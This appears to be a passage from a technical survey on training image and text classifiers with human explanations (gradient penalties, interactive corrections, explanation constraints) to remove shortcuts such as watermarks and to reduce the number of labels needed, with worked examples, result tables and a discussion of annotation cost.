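The automatic version can find groups that nobody has labelled by looking for validation images whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest of their class. In ImageNet, it separated pictures of tench (a fish) that include a person from those that don't, and cooked cauliflower from raw. Retraining after the deletions raised worst-group accuracy in the classes that the researchers tried to repair, although each class had only 50 test images. A person still has to look at the groups and decide whether the difference matters.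 In a fourth task, sentence inference, the researchers themselves chose the pattern in the scores that matched negation words, a cue they already knew about.

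## Training on human explanations to need fewer labels

A label doesn't show which feature decides the class, but an explanation can rule out models that use the wrong one. If an annotator marks the watermark as irrelevant, even a watermarked image of class B, which the shortcut classifies correctly, is evidence against the shortcut. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (2021) describes class labels as the minimum possible supervision for a task. With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information, while an explanation can carry much more.

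### Penalising what a person marks as irrelevant

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add such marks to the training loss:

$$L=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error over examples $n$ and classes $k$, and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term penalizes gradients, as RR-ClArC does, but with respect to the input features. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.

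Suppose a model reduces each image to two numbers, $x_1$ for the object and $x_2$ for the watermark, and gives class B the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)})$. Its weights are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=2$, so it relies mostly on the watermark. For a watermarked B image with $x_1=x_2=1$, $p$ is 0.95. An ordinary training step of size 1 raises both weights by about 0.05, which slightly strengthens the shortcut. If an annotator marks $x_2$ as irrelevant, the gradient in the middle term is $(1-2p)\,w_2=-1.81$, and its square is 3.28. With $\lambda_1=0.05$ and no penalty on large weights, a step of the same size lowers $w_2$ to 1.85 and raises $w_1$ to 1.01.

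Since validation accuracy can hide a shortcut, Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size. If $\lambda_1$ is much larger, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A small network scored 55% on this test, while the same network scored 96% on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised its accuracy to the level reached without squares.

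Another test measured the saving in labels, using artificial images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. The network always learned the corner rule, and needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When the researchers marked every pixel except the corners as irrelevant, the network needed fewer than 100. This is close to a best case, because the marks were the same for every image and showed the network which four of the 25 pixels to compare.

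Marking only the corners forced the network to learn the other rule and lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. That rule is probably harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4. An explanation that removes an easy shortcut can therefore increase the number of labels a model needs.

If nobody can supply the marks, the same loss can be used to train several models for an expert to choose from. Ross and colleagues trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trained another network, and repeated the process. On the digits, the second network matched the accuracy of one trained without the squares, though some later networks began to use the squares again.

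### Correcting the model's own explanations

Marking every image in advance wastes effort on images where the model already uses the right feature. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, describe a loop in which a person responds to the model's explanations:

1. The program selects an unlabelled example, such as one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the model's prediction and a LIME explanation of it.
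3. The person corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
4. The program makes copies of the example in which the marked part is random or comes from another example. The copies keep the label.
5. The program retrains the model on the enlarged dataset and returns to step 1.

Ordinary active learning gives the person no way to correct a model that is right for the wrong reason. Teso and Kersting tested the altered copies on small pictures of clothing with the same kind of misleading square. One copy per training image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three raised it to 85%, about the same as the gradient penalty. But the annotator was a program that made no mistakes and corrected every training image, so the test shows that the corrections work but not how few would be enough.

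*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a more realistic case. The researchers trained a network to recognise a fungal disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its accuracy was 99%, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Clustering the heatmaps showed that the network recognised diseased samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, and the researchers retrained the network with a penalty for using it.

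| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction lowered the score by four points on the ordinary test, where the network could still use the gel to predict the answer, and raised it by 6 and 32 points on two tests where it could not. The biologist spent little time on the correction because a single decision covered every image. No setting of the penalty made the network trained on ordinary colour photographs of the leaves ignore the background completely, perhaps because ordinary colours show less of the disease.

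### How many labels an explanation replaces

*ALICE* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) measured the reduction in labels on photographs of 25 bird species, with 15 training images of each. The system finds the pairs of species that the network represents most similarly and asks an expert how to tell them apart. For two kinds of gull, the expert answered that one has a black ring near the tip of its bill and the other has a red spot. A simple parser picks out the word "bill". The system then crops the bill from every training image of the two species and trains a small extra classifier on the crops and the full images.

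| Training | Accuracy on species |
|---|---|
| 375 images | 59.5% |
| 375 images and 12 explanations | 76.1% |
| 375 images and 12 explanations, with random body parts cropped | 64.4% |
| 500 images | 66.8% |
| 750 images | 75.9% |

Twelve explanations were worth about 375 more images, or roughly 30 each. However, the extra classifiers alone, without any crops, raised accuracy to between 66% and 67%, about as much as 125 more images did. The explanations themselves were therefore worth about 250 images, or about 20 each. Their content clearly mattered, because cropping random body parts did much worse.

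The crops also relied on the dataset's existing labels for where each body part was, which this count leaves out. With 30 images per pair of species and an average of 2.4 body parts per explanation, the 12 explanations used up to about 850 of these locations. A team whose dataset lacks them would have to pay someone to mark them or find a model that can.

The second task was to recognise how two people in a photograph were related. Eight explanations, for example that teammates appear with balls and colleagues with laptops, raised accuracy from 33.7% to 36.4%. Adding 105 images to the original 264 instead gave 36.3%, so each explanation was worth about 13 images. This estimate is much less certain, because a difference of under three points on 802 test images could be partly due to chance.

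In *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) let the expert correct the whole attribution instead of only marking irrelevant features. If the expert gives feature $i$ the occlusion score $R_i^*$, the program adds a copy of the training example with that feature set to its baseline value and the target set to $y-R_i^*$. For a house that costs 300,000, an expert might say that the garden accounts for 20,000 of the price. The program then adds the same house without a garden to the training data, at a price of 280,000.

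The researchers report that this increased sample efficiency by more than 50% in all their experiments. On artificial data from a linear model with five features, one fully explained example was enough to learn the model exactly. Such a model has six unknowns (five weights and a constant), and the explained example supplies six numbers (one label and five attributions). Six ordinary labels would also supply six numbers, so in this case the method needs fewer examples but may not reduce the expert's effort.

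In the test on house prices, the correct attributions came from a model trained on the complete dataset, so the simulated expert knew far more than a person would. A more realistic test involved predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The researchers, who are not experts on the subject, encoded the phrase "women and children first" as attributions. This improved accuracy more than marking irrelevant features did. All the methods received randomly chosen examples, so the results do not show whether explanations would beat uncertainty sampling.

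### When constraints reduce the number of labels

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, work out the conditions for a saving. They start with a set of candidate models and keep only $\mathcal H_\tau$, those that violate the explanations by at most $\tau$ on average. If training picks the model in this set that best fits $n$ labelled examples, its error on new data is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most about

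$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H_\tau}\mathrm{err}(h)\;+\;2R_n(\mathcal H_\tau)\;+\;2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The first term is the error of the best model in the set. $R_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well models in the set can fit random labels on $n$ examples. A smaller set fits random labels less well, so the second term falls. But if the explanations exclude every good model, the first term rises, and more labels cannot lower it. The exact bound also has some slack, because the program can check the explanations only on a sample. The slack shrinks as people explain more examples, and these examples do not need labels.

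The saving is easiest to compute for a linear model whose inputs lie evenly on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If an explanation gives the direction of the weights to within an angle $\tau$, the usual bound on $R_n$ shrinks by the factor

$$p\,\sin\tau+\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad p=\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt d\,\sin\tau}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where erf is the standard error function. With 100 dimensions and an angle of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, the factor is 0.21. Since the bound falls with the square root of $n$, the second term reaches the same value with about one twenty-second of the labels.

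Neural networks need more precise explanations. Pukdee and colleagues consider a two-layer network with $m$ hidden neurons whose output weights have absolute values summing to at most $B$. An explanation that gives the network's gradient to within $\tau$ improves on the usual bound only if $\tau<2B/(3m)$. With $B=10$ and 50 neurons, $\tau$ has to be below about 0.13. Both results also assume the explanation describes the entire gradient, whereas marking a watermark indicates only that a few parts of the gradient should be zero.

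In practice, rough explanations can still help. For YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, the researchers took their explanations from simple rules, such as one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a positive review. Their method beat the alternatives at most training set sizes they tried. In their experiments with artificial data, ordinary training on labelled and unlabelled data caught up as labels were added, which suggests that explanations help mainly when labels are scarce.

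### The price of an explanation

These savings are in the number of examples, but an explained example takes longer to produce than one with only a label. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged the helpfulness or harmlessness of responses in conversations. A judgment took about 57 seconds on average, and explaining it aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, so an explained judgment took about six times as long as a plain one.

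A 50% gain in sample efficiency means ten explained examples train a model as well as 15 that are only labelled. This saves time only if explaining an example adds less than half the time it takes to label it. At the speeds in *PERSONAJUDGE*, the ten explained examples would take about an hour and the 15 labels about 14 minutes. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge they do not know whether their method saves time.

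The bird explanations could save time even if they take this long to write, provided that locating the body parts takes no extra work. Liang and colleagues did not time their expert, but they cite studies of other tasks in which an explanation took about twice as long as a label. Their bird watcher probably took longer than that, because he or she consulted a field guide before writing each answer. But if each explanation replaces 20 labelled images, writing one could take up to 20 times as long as finding and labelling an image without increasing the total time.

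The effort required also depends on the type of explanation. Teso and Kersting cite earlier work in which people sometimes found it easier to mark relevant features than to give labels. Rules that cover a whole dataset, like the biologist's decision about the background, take almost no effort per example.

Labels are also becoming cheaper, which makes explanations harder to justify. *CrowdAgent* (2025) compares the cost of different labelling approaches at the same accuracy, 88.45%. Its system saves money by having language models and smaller models label most examples, and sending only the most ambiguous ones to people. It doesn't collect explanations. A fair test of explanations would give two groups of annotators the same number of hours to label examples, ask only one group to explain its labels as well, and compare the resulting models.

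### Wrong or unhelpful explanations

Annotators make mistakes, and Schramowski and colleagues note that even scientists do not always know the right reasons for a prediction. Even a plausible annotation can do a lot of harm. When Michiels and colleagues repeatedly marked the least important feature of each example as completely irrelevant, a linear model's error grew without limit, because the feature did matter a little.

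Several methods partly address wrong marks. Ross and colleagues use a penalty instead of a ban, so strong evidence in the labels can outweigh a wrong mark. The slack $\tau$ has the same purpose. When several people mark the same text, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) keeps only the words that at least half of them chose. Voting removes individual errors but not mistakes that most annotators share.

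For text, it is less clear that explanations help because of their content. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found that, for models that identify how two things in a sentence are related, randomly corrupted explanations helped about as much as real ones. The paper suggests that the benefit comes from extra text that training can adjust. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a study that used people's eye movements to guide a model's attention and found mostly no improvement. A study that reports a gain from written explanations should therefore include a control with scrambled ones, as the bird study did with random body parts.

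### Shortcuts that survive the penalty

A model can have a gradient penalty of zero and still rely on the cue. Let $t$ be the strength of a watermark, with $t=0$ for an unmarked image and $t=1$ for a marked one, and suppose a model's score for class B is $3t^2-2t^3$. The gradient is zero at both values, so the penalty is zero on every training image, but adding the watermark still raises the score from 0 to 1.

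Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a similar result for a family of smooth functions. Zero gradients at the training points prevent this failure only if the function changes very slowly everywhere, and forcing it to do so can lower accuracy. They propose adversarial training in which the search for the worst change covers only the marked features:

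$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $m_n$ is 1 for the marked features and 0 elsewhere, and $\kappa$ limits the size of the change $\epsilon$. In the watermark example, a $\kappa$ of 1 would expose the shortcut at once.

This works less well when many features are irrelevant, because the search may miss the worst change. A simpler version adds random noise to the marked features. Heo and colleagues analyse this version for a linear model in which $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target and the core feature equals the target plus noise of variance $1/K$. The core feature gets a weight of $K/(K+D)$, which for $K=10$ is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 with 90. Combining the worst-case search with the gradient penalty did best, with 20 to 90% fewer errors than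 the best earlier method.

How much this weakness matters depends on the data. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on the digit and clothing pictures with misleading squares, and on photographs of skin lesions. The last column gives the share of the LIME explanation that fell on the square in the clothing pictures.

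| Method | Digits, accuracy | Clothing, accuracy | Skin lesions, accuracy | Share on the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squares in training | 98.8% | 89.1% | – | – |
| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% | 57.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% | 27.4% |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 31.1% |
| Reward for using the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 51.4% |

On the clothing images, the gradient penalty cut the square's share of the gradients from 25% to 0%, but this is weak evidence of success because training minimised those gradients directly. Accuracy was as high as without squares, so much of the 27% that LIME still assigned to the square was probably a false alarm. The skin lesion results are harder to judge. Accuracy did not improve, but if the test photographs contained the same cue as the training ones, accuracy on them could not show whether the correction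 had worked.

### Language models as explainers

People's explanations are slow to collect and inconsistent. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that recent research has therefore turned to language models to write them. *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses a language model to mark the words that justify a label. The researchers first compared its marks with human ones on hateful comments, then refined its instructions with 30 hand-marked examples for each of two other datasets. On CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, 85% of the words it marked were correct, and it found 92% of the words it should have marked. These figures may be optimistic if they come from the same few sentences that guided the instructions.

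Pukdee and colleagues suggest using a segmentation model, which separates objects from their background, to mark the background in unlabelled photographs. This would have worked for the leaves on the gel, but it would miss a cue on the object itself.

A language model can also rely on the same shortcut it is supposed to correct. If it treats "never" as a sign of contradiction, it will mark "never" as a good reason. *Learning to Explain* keeps only the examples where the language model predicts the dataset's label, to avoid explanations of wrong answers. Like the filter based on Shapley values, this filter could remove the counterexamples that a team needs.
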